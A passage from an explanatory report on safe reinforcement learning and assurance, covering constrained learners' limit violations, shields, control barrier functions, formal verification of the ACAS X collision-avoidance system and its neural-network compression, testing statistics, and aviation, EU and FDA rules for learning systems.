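where η sets how fast the price moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation, which rises when the safety cost is above the limit and can fall when the policy is cautious.

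Suppose the delivery robot saves an average of 2.8 minutes per trip by taking the corridor, but bumps into people there 0.3 times per trip. It bumps into nobody on the long route, and the building's owner allows an average of 0.1 bumps per trip. Taking the corridor is worthwhile if 0.3 × λ is less than 2.8, which means the penalty per bump, λ, must be below about 9.3 minutes. If η is 5 and the program updates λ after each batch of trips, λ rises by 1 after a batch in the corridor and falls by 0.5 after a batch on the long route. Starting from a λ of 0, the robot takes the corridor for ten batches, then repeats a cycle of two batches on the long route and one in the corridor.

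Over each cycle the robot averages exactly 0.1 bumps per trip. But its bump rate was three times the limit for the first ten batches, and if an engineer froze its policy during a corridor batch, the robot would always take the corridor. The best policy within the limit takes the corridor at random, with probability one third. No bump penalty makes that policy the only optimal one, because at a penalty of 9.3 minutes the robot is indifferent between the routes.

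A neural-network policy changes more gradually, but it can oscillate for the same reason. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) explain that the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on the safety cost, is still low when violations begin and still high after they have stopped. One remedy, PID control, adjusts the multiplier using the current excess, its rate of change and its accumulated total. Belouadah and colleagues instead add a temporary penalty whenever the policy is over the limit. The penalty is weaker where a small change in the policy has a large effect on the safety cost, to keep the correction from overshooting.

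*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single penalty weight works for a safety limit on a whole run but not for a limit in every state. For example, the robot needs a high penalty for unsafe actions beside the stairs and a low one in an empty hall.

### How often constrained learners exceed their limits

Tomilin and colleagues trained each method on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one task a ball steers between hazards, and in another a humanoid has to keep below a speed limit. The average safety cost had to stay below 25 per run. The table gives the share of the 24 combinations in which the finished policy met this limit, and the number in which the method had the highest reward of those that did:

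| Method | Within the limit | Highest reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring the safety cost | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with the safety cost subtracted from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| The same with PID control | 79% | 1 |
| FOCOPS, which restricts each policy update | 83% | 6 |
| P3O, which raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |

The method that kept to the limit most reliably seldom had the highest reward. The figures also cover only finished policies. When Tomilin and colleagues examined four constrained methods during training on the humanoid speed task, all four ended within the limit, but all except FOCOPS exceeded it at some point. P3O exceeded it by more than 25 on average over all of training. In two of the navigation tasks, every method broke the limit noticeably because the agent had to discover which behavior was unsafe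 before it could avoid it.

PPO with a Lagrange multiplier did less well in tests by Belouadah and colleagues, finishing above the same limit of 25 on four of nine tasks, with a highest average of 30.5. They trained it for 10 million steps, a fiftieth of the number in *CRAX*, which may explain part of the difference, though the tasks also differed. Their own method finished below 25 on all nine tasks, but it exceeded the limit in an average of 78 of its 500 rounds of training, compared with 115 for PPO with a multiplier. On two tasks, it exceeded the limit at least as often as PPO with a multiplier did.

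Some of these violations follow from how the problem is set up. Where more harm brings more reward, the best permitted policy causes as much harm as the limit allows, so small random changes push it over the limit about half the time. Engineers can train with a stricter limit to leave a margin, but this reduces the reward. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit from 25 to 15, the policy lost far more reward than it gained when they raised it to 35.

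Results from other tests vary with the task and the measure. In the power plant scheduling tests in *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), two methods based on the SAC algorithm continued to break limits on how fast plants may change their output, considerably more often than the other methods. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report up to 74% fewer violations with a different way of adjusting the penalty for violations. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports that a simulated robot exceeded most of its limits less than 6% of the time, but notes that this figure does not show by how much. The speed limit also conflicted with the task, because a robot that always obeyed it could not have reached the most distant targets in time.

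*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) replaces the average with a measure that gives bad runs more weight. It reports no violations, based on the finished policy's speed in 100 runs, which are too few to rule out a violation rate of 2%.

Rare disasters are even easier to miss. Tomilin and colleagues averaged the safety cost over 128 test runs. A policy that causes 1,000 units of damage in one run out of 1,000 has an 88% chance of causing none in 128 runs.

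### Planning for the worst model

When the danger comes from an uncertain model, a planner can prepare for a whole set of plausible models. *Robust planning* chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest under the model in the set that is worst for it. The planner usually applies this rule at each step of Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × min over T in the set of Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

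Suppose the delivery robot has found the corridor blocked on two of ten trips. A 95% confidence interval for q, the chance of a blockage, runs from about 0.06 to 0.51. At 0.51 the corridor averages 12.2 minutes, so the robust planner chooses the long route, which takes 10 minutes. If q is really 0.2, the long route is 2.8 minutes slower than the corridor on average. With 40 blockages in 200 trips, the interval narrows to between 0.15 and 0.26. The corridor then averages 8.2 minutes at worst, so the planner chooses it.

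UCRL2, the optimistic exploration algorithm, considers a similar set of models but plans with the most favourable one, so it would try the corridor after ten trips. The robust planner avoids the corridor, so the 190 further records that would change its choice have to come from another source.

Choosing the worst model separately at each step can also make the planner too pessimistic. Suppose a route passes through two corridors, and a tenant keeps crates in one of them, but nobody knows which. The corridor with the crates has a blockage rate of 0.5 and takes 12 minutes on average, while the other has a rate of 0.1 and takes 5.6 minutes. The route therefore averages 17.6 minutes whichever corridor holds the crates. A planner that assumes the worst in each corridor expects 24 minutes and would prefer a 20-minute alternative.

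### Shields

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, without changing the policy. One kind, the *shield*, comes from formal methods, the branch of engineering that proves properties of systems mathematically. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes the general procedure, in which engineers supply a model and a precise rule, and a program either finds a strategy that obeys the rule in every possible run of the model or shows that none exists.

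To keep the delivery robot off a staircase, engineers could divide the floor into cells and describe the robot by its speed and the number of cells between it and the edge. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one cell per step, and then it moves. A program computes the shield in three steps, and the fourth happens in use:

1. It marks every state in which the robot has gone over the edge.
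2. It marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
3. For each remaining state, it lists the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.
4. When the policy proposes an action on the list, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the shield substitutes one that is on the list.

The second step finds states in which an accident is unavoidable. Suppose the robot is moving at three cells per step with two cells left. If it slows to two, it uses up both cells, and if it then slows to one, it still goes over. The shield therefore has to intervene before the robot reaches such a state. At two cells per step with four cells left, the robot may keep its speed because it can still stop in time, but the shield replaces any action that would speed it up.

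This calculation needs a list of possible results but no probabilities. If the model omits the possibility that the brakes fail on a wet floor, the robot can still fall. If the model allows the brakes to fail any number of times, the robot can guarantee it won't fall only by never moving towards the stairs. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system".

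The rules can also conflict. In Singapore, one official driving handbook advises leaving one metre when passing a parked car, while another prohibits crossing a double white line. If a car is parked beside such a line, a driverless vehicle may be unable to pass without breaking one of the rules, so engineers have to decide which takes priority.

Adding a safety component can create a hazard. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a vehicle that had to make a tight turn near a concrete barrier. To protect the steering system, its controller limited how quickly the wheels could turn at low speed, so the vehicle drifted off its path towards the barrier. The safety system then slowed the vehicle, which tightened the steering limit further. Although each component did what its designers intended, the vehicle could get stuck at the corner, stuttering in the middle of an intersection.

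A system can instead learn which actions to block. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method had far fewer training runs with violations than PPO with a multiplier. But the method had more violations early in training than later, because it had not yet learned the rules. A shield computed in advance avoids those early violations if its model is right.

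### Control barrier functions

For a robot that moves continuously, engineers can use a *control barrier function*, h. It is positive in safe positions, zero at the boundary of the safe region and negative beyond it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use the condition

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, a robot that starts in the safe region stays there.

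For the staircase, let h be the robot's distance from the edge in metres, minus a margin of 0.2. If the robot heads straight for the edge, h falls at the robot's speed, so with α = 1 per second its speed in metres per second may be at most h. The limit is 2 metres per second at 2.2 metres from the edge, 1 at 1.2 metres, and 0.5 at 0.7 metres.

The filter makes the smallest change to the proposed velocity that satisfies the condition. Suppose the policy proposes, at 0.7 metres from the edge, moving at 0.8 metres per second towards the stairs and 0.6 alongside them. The filter reduces the speed towards the stairs to 0.5 and leaves the speed alongside them at 0.6. With a single condition of this kind, a short formula gives the adjusted velocity, so the computer does not have to search for it at every step.

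The example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. If it can slow by only 0.5 metres per second each second, it needs 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and it goes over the edge even though the filter approved its speed. With α = 0.5, the filter would allow only 1 metre per second at the same distance from the edge, and the robot could stop within 1 metre. The filter must also check the speed often enough. If it checked only every two seconds, it could allow a robot 1.2 metres from the edge to move at 1 metre per second, and the robot could travel 2 metres before the next check.

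### Training with a filter and removing it

A filter needs reliable measurements and computing time whenever the robot operates. Yang and colleagues therefore tried using one only in training. The filter corrected the policy's actions, and the reward included a penalty for proposing actions that needed correction. They tested this in 1,000 random simulated environments in which a robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything:

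| Used in training | Success with the filter in use | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter alone did badly without it, probably because the filter had always prevented the consequences of unsafe proposals and nothing had discouraged the policy from making them. The penalty accounts for most of the success without a filter. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is within sampling error, though the combination's advantage was clearer (91.7% to 87.6%) when random disturbances affected the robot's motion.

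Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it in the real world without a filter. It walked around obstacles even when its commands would have taken it into them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps, where a policy trained without their method stumbled. They show these runs but give no success rates for the physical robot.

The theorem in their paper covers a controller that satisfies the barrier condition everywhere, on a simplified model in which the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity. In that case, h can fall below zero only by an error that shrinks as the time steps get shorter. The paper describes the result as safe deployment without a runtime filter, but the theorem does not show that the trained network satisfies the condition once the filter stops correcting it. In the simulated tests, removing the filter raised failures from 10 to 73 per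 1,000. The evidence that the trained policy tends to avoid danger comes from tests, not a proof.

### Widening a safe region

These filters keep the system within a safe region that engineers define in advance. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) showed how a learner can start with a small safe region and extend it. The learner needs a rough model and a policy that is already safe near a target state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. It estimates the model's errors with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives each prediction a confidence interval.

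To check whether a region is safe, the learner uses a *Lyapunov function*, a number that resembles energy and is zero only at the target. If this number falls at every step from every state in a suitable region, the system can't leave the region and eventually reaches the target. The learner proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the largest region in which the number falls even under the least favourable prediction within the confidence intervals.
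2. Within that region, it picks the state and action about which it is most uncertain, provided that the result is sure to stay inside.
3. It tries that action, records the result and returns to safety with its present policy.
4. It updates the model and the policy, then computes the region again.

The new data narrow the intervals, so the verified region can grow. In a simulated test, the initial model had the wrong mass for the pendulum and ignored friction. After 50 measurements the safe region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell.

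The proof guarantees safety with high probability for all states together. In the experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used narrower intervals to learn faster, which weakened the guarantee to a high probability for each state separately. The method also checks a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, it needs 10,000 checks for a pendulum's angle and speed, but it would need 10²⁴ for the twelve variables in Bai and colleagues' simplified model of two aircraft.

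Berkenkamp and colleagues state that safe learning of this kind is impossible in general without further assumptions, which agrees with the argument about traps. They assume that similar actions in similar states have similar results. A staircase breaks this assumption, because the floor is level right up to the edge. A robot that had measured its motion at 2 metres, 1 metre and 10 centimetres from the edge would have no evidence of the drop. Plaut and colleagues' learner, which asks a mentor for help, depends on a similar assumption.

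### Waymo's learned driver and its separate check

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, combines a learned policy with a separate check. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving system is trained partly by RL in simulation. Waymo's largest driving models are too big to run in the car, so it trains smaller ones to imitate them. In the car, a smaller model proposes trajectories and a separate validation layer verifies them. The smaller model also produces an explicit list of objects and road features, which Waymo says makes such checks possible.

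Waymo uses a program to flag poor driving in recorded trips. The company then generates better alternatives, trains its driving software on them, and tests the new version in simulation before releasing it. The software does not learn continuously on the road.

Waymo does not explain which rules the validation layer applies or what happens to a trajectory that fails. Waymo writes that the model that generates trajectories also supplies signals for validating them. If the check depends on those signals, an object the model misses could be missing from both the plan and the check.

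The company reports more than 100 million driverless miles and fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. These self-reported figures cover the whole system, so they do not show how much the check contributes. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company published its account after several deadly incidents involving pets.

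### Prior knowledge in safe learning

A learner that uses a Lagrange multiplier needs no model, but it finds its safety limit by exceeding it. To prevent these violations, engineers have to supply a set of plausible models, the possible results of each action, or a policy that is already safe. Safe RL therefore relies on the assumptions of planning, and its guarantees fail when those assumptions are wrong.

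However, the engineers may need to know much less than they would for planning. To keep the delivery robot off the stairs, a filter needs the robot's position, the location of the edge and the strength of the brakes. It does not need q, so the robot can keep learning by trial and error whether the corridor is worth taking.

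## Evidence needed before deployment

Before an autonomous system carries passengers or works among the public, its makers usually have to convince an outside assessor, such as a regulator, that it is safe enough. The evidence they can offer depends on how they produced the policy and whether it will change in use.

### What an assessor can check

For a planner such as ACAS X, an assessor can examine the model, the penalties and the computed table separately. Records of real flights show whether the model's probabilities are realistic. The penalties are a short list of numbers that experts can debate. The assessor can find any mistake in the calculation by running it again or by checking that every entry in the table satisfies Bellman's equation.

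For a policy trained by trial and error in a simulator, the assessor can examine the simulator and the reward in much the same way. The finished network is harder to check. Training involves random choices, so a second run normally produces a different network. For a large problem, there is no quick way to confirm that either network is the best policy for its reward. Individual weights have no meaning that an assessor could approve or reject, so the assessor has to rely on the training records and tests of the network's behaviour.

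Engineers often call planners transparent for these reasons, but the description fits the model and the costs better than it fits the table. One version of the ACAS X table covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice, and reading one per second would take more than 20,000 years. Each entry gives a score for each advisory but not the reasons for it. The experts surprised by the delay in ACAS X's alerts might not have foreseen it even if they had read the model and the costs in full.

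Ordinary software tests aren't enough for ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. They typically try to run every path through a program at least once, but most of ACAS X's decisions come from data in a table, so a test could cover every path while using very few of the table's entries.

### What theorem proving established

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the whole table by computer, for the FAA and together with the system's developers. They worked in three steps:

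1. For each advisory, they traced every path the aircraft might follow if the pilot obeyed. The advisory's *safe region* contains the positions of the other aircraft from which none of these paths leads to a near mid-air collision.
2. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. It confirmed that no near-collision can occur if the system issues each advisory only when the other aircraft is in that advisory's safe region.
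3. They compared the table's advice with the safe regions at every point of its grid.

The theorem assumes that the sensors are perfect and that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed. The pilot's own aircraft may change its vertical speed but not turn. The pilot has to respond within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration.

A pilot's delay in responding greatly affects how quickly the aircraft gains height. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude and one is instructed to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If its pilot responds at once with an acceleration of a quarter of *g*, the aircraft is 100 feet higher after 5.6 seconds. If the pilot takes three seconds to respond, the analysis also allows for the worst movement during the delay, a downward acceleration of a third of *g*, and the aircraft then takes 17 seconds in total to reach the same height.

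With the three-second delay, the table gave an advisory outside the safe region at 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, even though a safe advisory existed. The other 97.7% includes points where the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to help, so the table's advice was safe at fewer than 97.7% of the points. Some points are also more likely to occur in flight than others, so the share of real encounters with unsafe advice could be higher or lower than 2.3%.

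In one of the conflicts, the other aircraft was 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at 3,000 feet per minute while the pilot's own aircraft climbed at the same rate. If both had carried on, they would have passed about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table advised the pilot not to climb, but levelling off at once would have brought the aircraft within 67 feet of each other vertically. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers then set out to improve.

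An earlier paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues), analysed the previous version of the system in 4,461,600 head-on situations. The system's advice failed the safety conditions in 44,306 of them, and a different advisory would have been safe in 32,782 of those. The paper reports a failure rate of 1.2%, but these counts give 1.0%.

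A conflict with the theorem is not always a fault in ACAS X, because the analysis assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory indefinitely. The real system can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later, and sometimes waits by design. Agreement at every grid point also does not guarantee safety between the points, where ACAS X interpolates the scores. Jeannin and colleagues show that an advisory can score best in the middle of a cell without scoring best at any corner.

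### Storing the table in a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns, which makes its table much larger. The full table needs hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). Keeping only one entry in 180 still leaves more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified aircraft computers would need less than about 120 megabytes. Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the reduced table's scores, and the networks take up 2.4 megabytes.

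Training the network to minimise the squared error in the scores did not work well, because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores and a small error can change the advice. When the table's advisory was a turn, the network gave the same advisory only 72% to 74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then put a heavier penalty on errors that lowered the score of the best advisory or raised the score of another, and agreement on turns rose to between 90% and 94%.

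A single large network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, each covering part of the problem. They tested these in 10 million simulated encounters:

| Version | Near-collisions | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| Small networks, first version | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Small networks, final version | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

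The first version of the network had 25% more near-collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty that made the table's scores jump suddenly. A network is a continuous function, so it reproduces such jumps badly. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output. They report that the final version was safer than the table, but the difference was 21 near-collisions, which could easily be due to chance.

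Value iteration computed the policy as a table, and these networks learned to copy it from examples through supervised learning, not trial and error. An assessor can therefore compare a network's advice with the table's at every grid point. A policy trained from scratch with PPO may use the same kind of network, but there is no table of correct answers to compare it with.

### What reachability analysis proved

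A network that agrees with the table on most points could still cause a collision by giving a few wrong advisories in succession. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) therefore analyses networks and aircraft together. It uses two simplified, publicly available systems: VerticalCAS, which gives instructions to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS, which gives instructions to turn.

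One method for checking a collision-avoidance network divides the possible situations into small cells. For each cell, a program finds every advisory the network could give there. A second calculation finds every cell the aircraft could reach one second later. The analysis repeats these steps until it reaches a near-collision or finds no new cells. It may include situations that can't occur, but it doesn't omit any that can, so if it finds no near-collision, the system is safe under the stated assumptions. If it does find one, the danger may be real or may come from the approximation.

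| System | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Pilot accelerates exactly as assumed after an advisory | Safe |
| | Acceleration differs by up to 5 feet per second squared | Safe |
| | Acceleration differs by up to 6 | Not proved |
| | Pilot responds up to 3 seconds late | Not proved until a rule blocked repeated reversals |
| HorizontalCAS | Aircraft turns exactly as assumed | Safe |
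| | Turn rates differ slightly | Not proved until retraining produced a network that alerts more often |
| | Other aircraft is equally fast | Not proved |
| | Position errors of up to 5% of the distance | Not proved |

VerticalCAS shrank from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes, partly because the other aircraft's vertical speed was left out, so the proof applies only when that aircraft is in level flight. HorizontalCAS shrank from 40.6 megabytes to 442 kilobytes. Its proof also assumes fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the aircraft with the system and 185 for the other.

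The networks for an early prototype of ACAS Xu itself did worse. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) started from every possible near-collision and calculated backwards which earlier situations could have led to it. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight, and still found collisions. The collisions alone don't show whether the bad advice came from the original table or from errors in the networks' copy of it.

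Bak and Tran rounded each situation to a grid to make exhaustive checks possible. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) similarly proposed rounding the system's inputs before they reach the network. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, and a program can check its output for each one.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, went further and corrected every error on the grid. They ran their networks on every point of the simplified tables and stored each wrong answer, with its correction, in a second table. In use, the system checks this table first and runs the network only if the table has no entry. The networks alone were right on 99.65% of the horizontal points and 97.77% of the vertical ones. With the correction tables included, the horizontal system took up 4.76 megabytes and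 the vertical system 222.83.

Christensen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and more than one for the vertical, but they are comparing simplified systems with a 4-gigabyte table for the real ACAS Xu. A plain list of the simplified tables' advice, at one byte per point, would take only about 2 megabytes for the horizontal system and 36 for the vertical, less than the networks and corrections together. The method may save more on a full-sized table, but this experiment does not show that. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the table at its grid points, so the combined system repeats any unsafe advice the table gives there.

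### How much testing is enough

Every proof above concerns a model, so an assessor also needs evidence from operation. If a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in n hours is e^(−r × n). This falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ r. A run of that length without a failure therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below r:

| Failure rate to rule out | Hours needed without a failure | Time for 1,000 machines working 10 hours a day |
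|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 300 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | About 820 years |

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours. The usual target for catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems is less than one per billion flight hours, which would take about 3 billion hours to show, so nobody can demonstrate it by test flights. The calculation assumes that conditions in service match those in the test.

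Simulation helps because it can skip the uneventful hours. If a dangerous encounter happened once in 1,000 flight hours, 10 million simulated encounters would represent 10 billion hours of flying. The result depends on whether the simulated encounters and pilots resemble real ones. Tests on recorded flights revealed that ACAS X issued too many alerts during approaches to parallel runways. The planner's model left out these approaches, and a simulator that also left them out would have missed the problem.

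Even 10 million random encounters can miss a rare fault. A deliberate search, such as Bak and Tran's calculation backwards from collisions, is much more likely to find it, but it does not show how often the fault would occur in service. A search that finds no faults proves the system is safe only if it covered every case.

This evidence applies only to the policy that the engineers tested. Suppose a company retrains its robots every month and wants to rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours or higher for each version. It would need about 417 robots working day and night without a failure, and would have the evidence only when the next version was due. A system that updates its policy after every trip never builds up such a record for any one policy.

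Some evidence can remain valid after part of a system changes. For example, a proof about a fixed safety filter still applies when the policy behind it changes, provided that the filter's model still holds. If a table is changed, engineers can compare the two versions entry by entry and test the places where they differ. The effects of a small change to a network are harder to isolate. When Julian and colleagues removed some of their network's connections, its advice changed at scattered points throughout the range of situations.

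### Rules for aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far concentrated on policies that developers train before approval and then freeze. Its March 2024 guidance, a concept paper on Level 1 and 2 machine learning, covers such models but not systems that learn in operation.

EASA published its first proposal for detailed specifications on 10 November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes the proposal as covering supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. That scope would include a network trained to copy the ACAS table but not one that learned the same task through reinforcement learning, even if both gave identical advice.

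In June, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of its guidance that includes reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. The draft, like the earlier issues, is guidance rather than law.

In a conference paper, EASA (2026) lists the evidence that authorities should ask for, including the system's intended function and limits, where the training data came from, how the system handles unusual conditions, and how its operator will detect declining performance after deployment. The effort should match the risk. EASA accepts that an AI tool used by aviation organisations in their work may not need its own approval if somebody independently checks all its output.

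The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which continues to change. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not approve either kind.

### Rules that allow planned changes

Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial when the provider specified them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Article 15 also requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the input for its later operation.

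The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but these high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Aircraft come under the Act mainly through aviation law, and EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

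The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called the *predetermined change control plan*. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. It must also state whether updates will happen automatically and whether every device will receive the same one. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

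If a similar rule covered the delivery robot, its maker might ask permission to re-estimate the chance of a blockage each month, using data from at least 200 recent trips. The plan could require a simulated test of each new policy and rule out any change to the filter that keeps the robot off the stairs. Retraining the robot to use a lift would need a new application.

Under such a plan, the assessor approves an update procedure without seeing the policies it will produce, so the procedure's tests must be very reliable. If each update had a 1% chance of being harmful yet passing the tests, a system updated weekly would have about a 41% chance of receiving at least one harmful update within a year.
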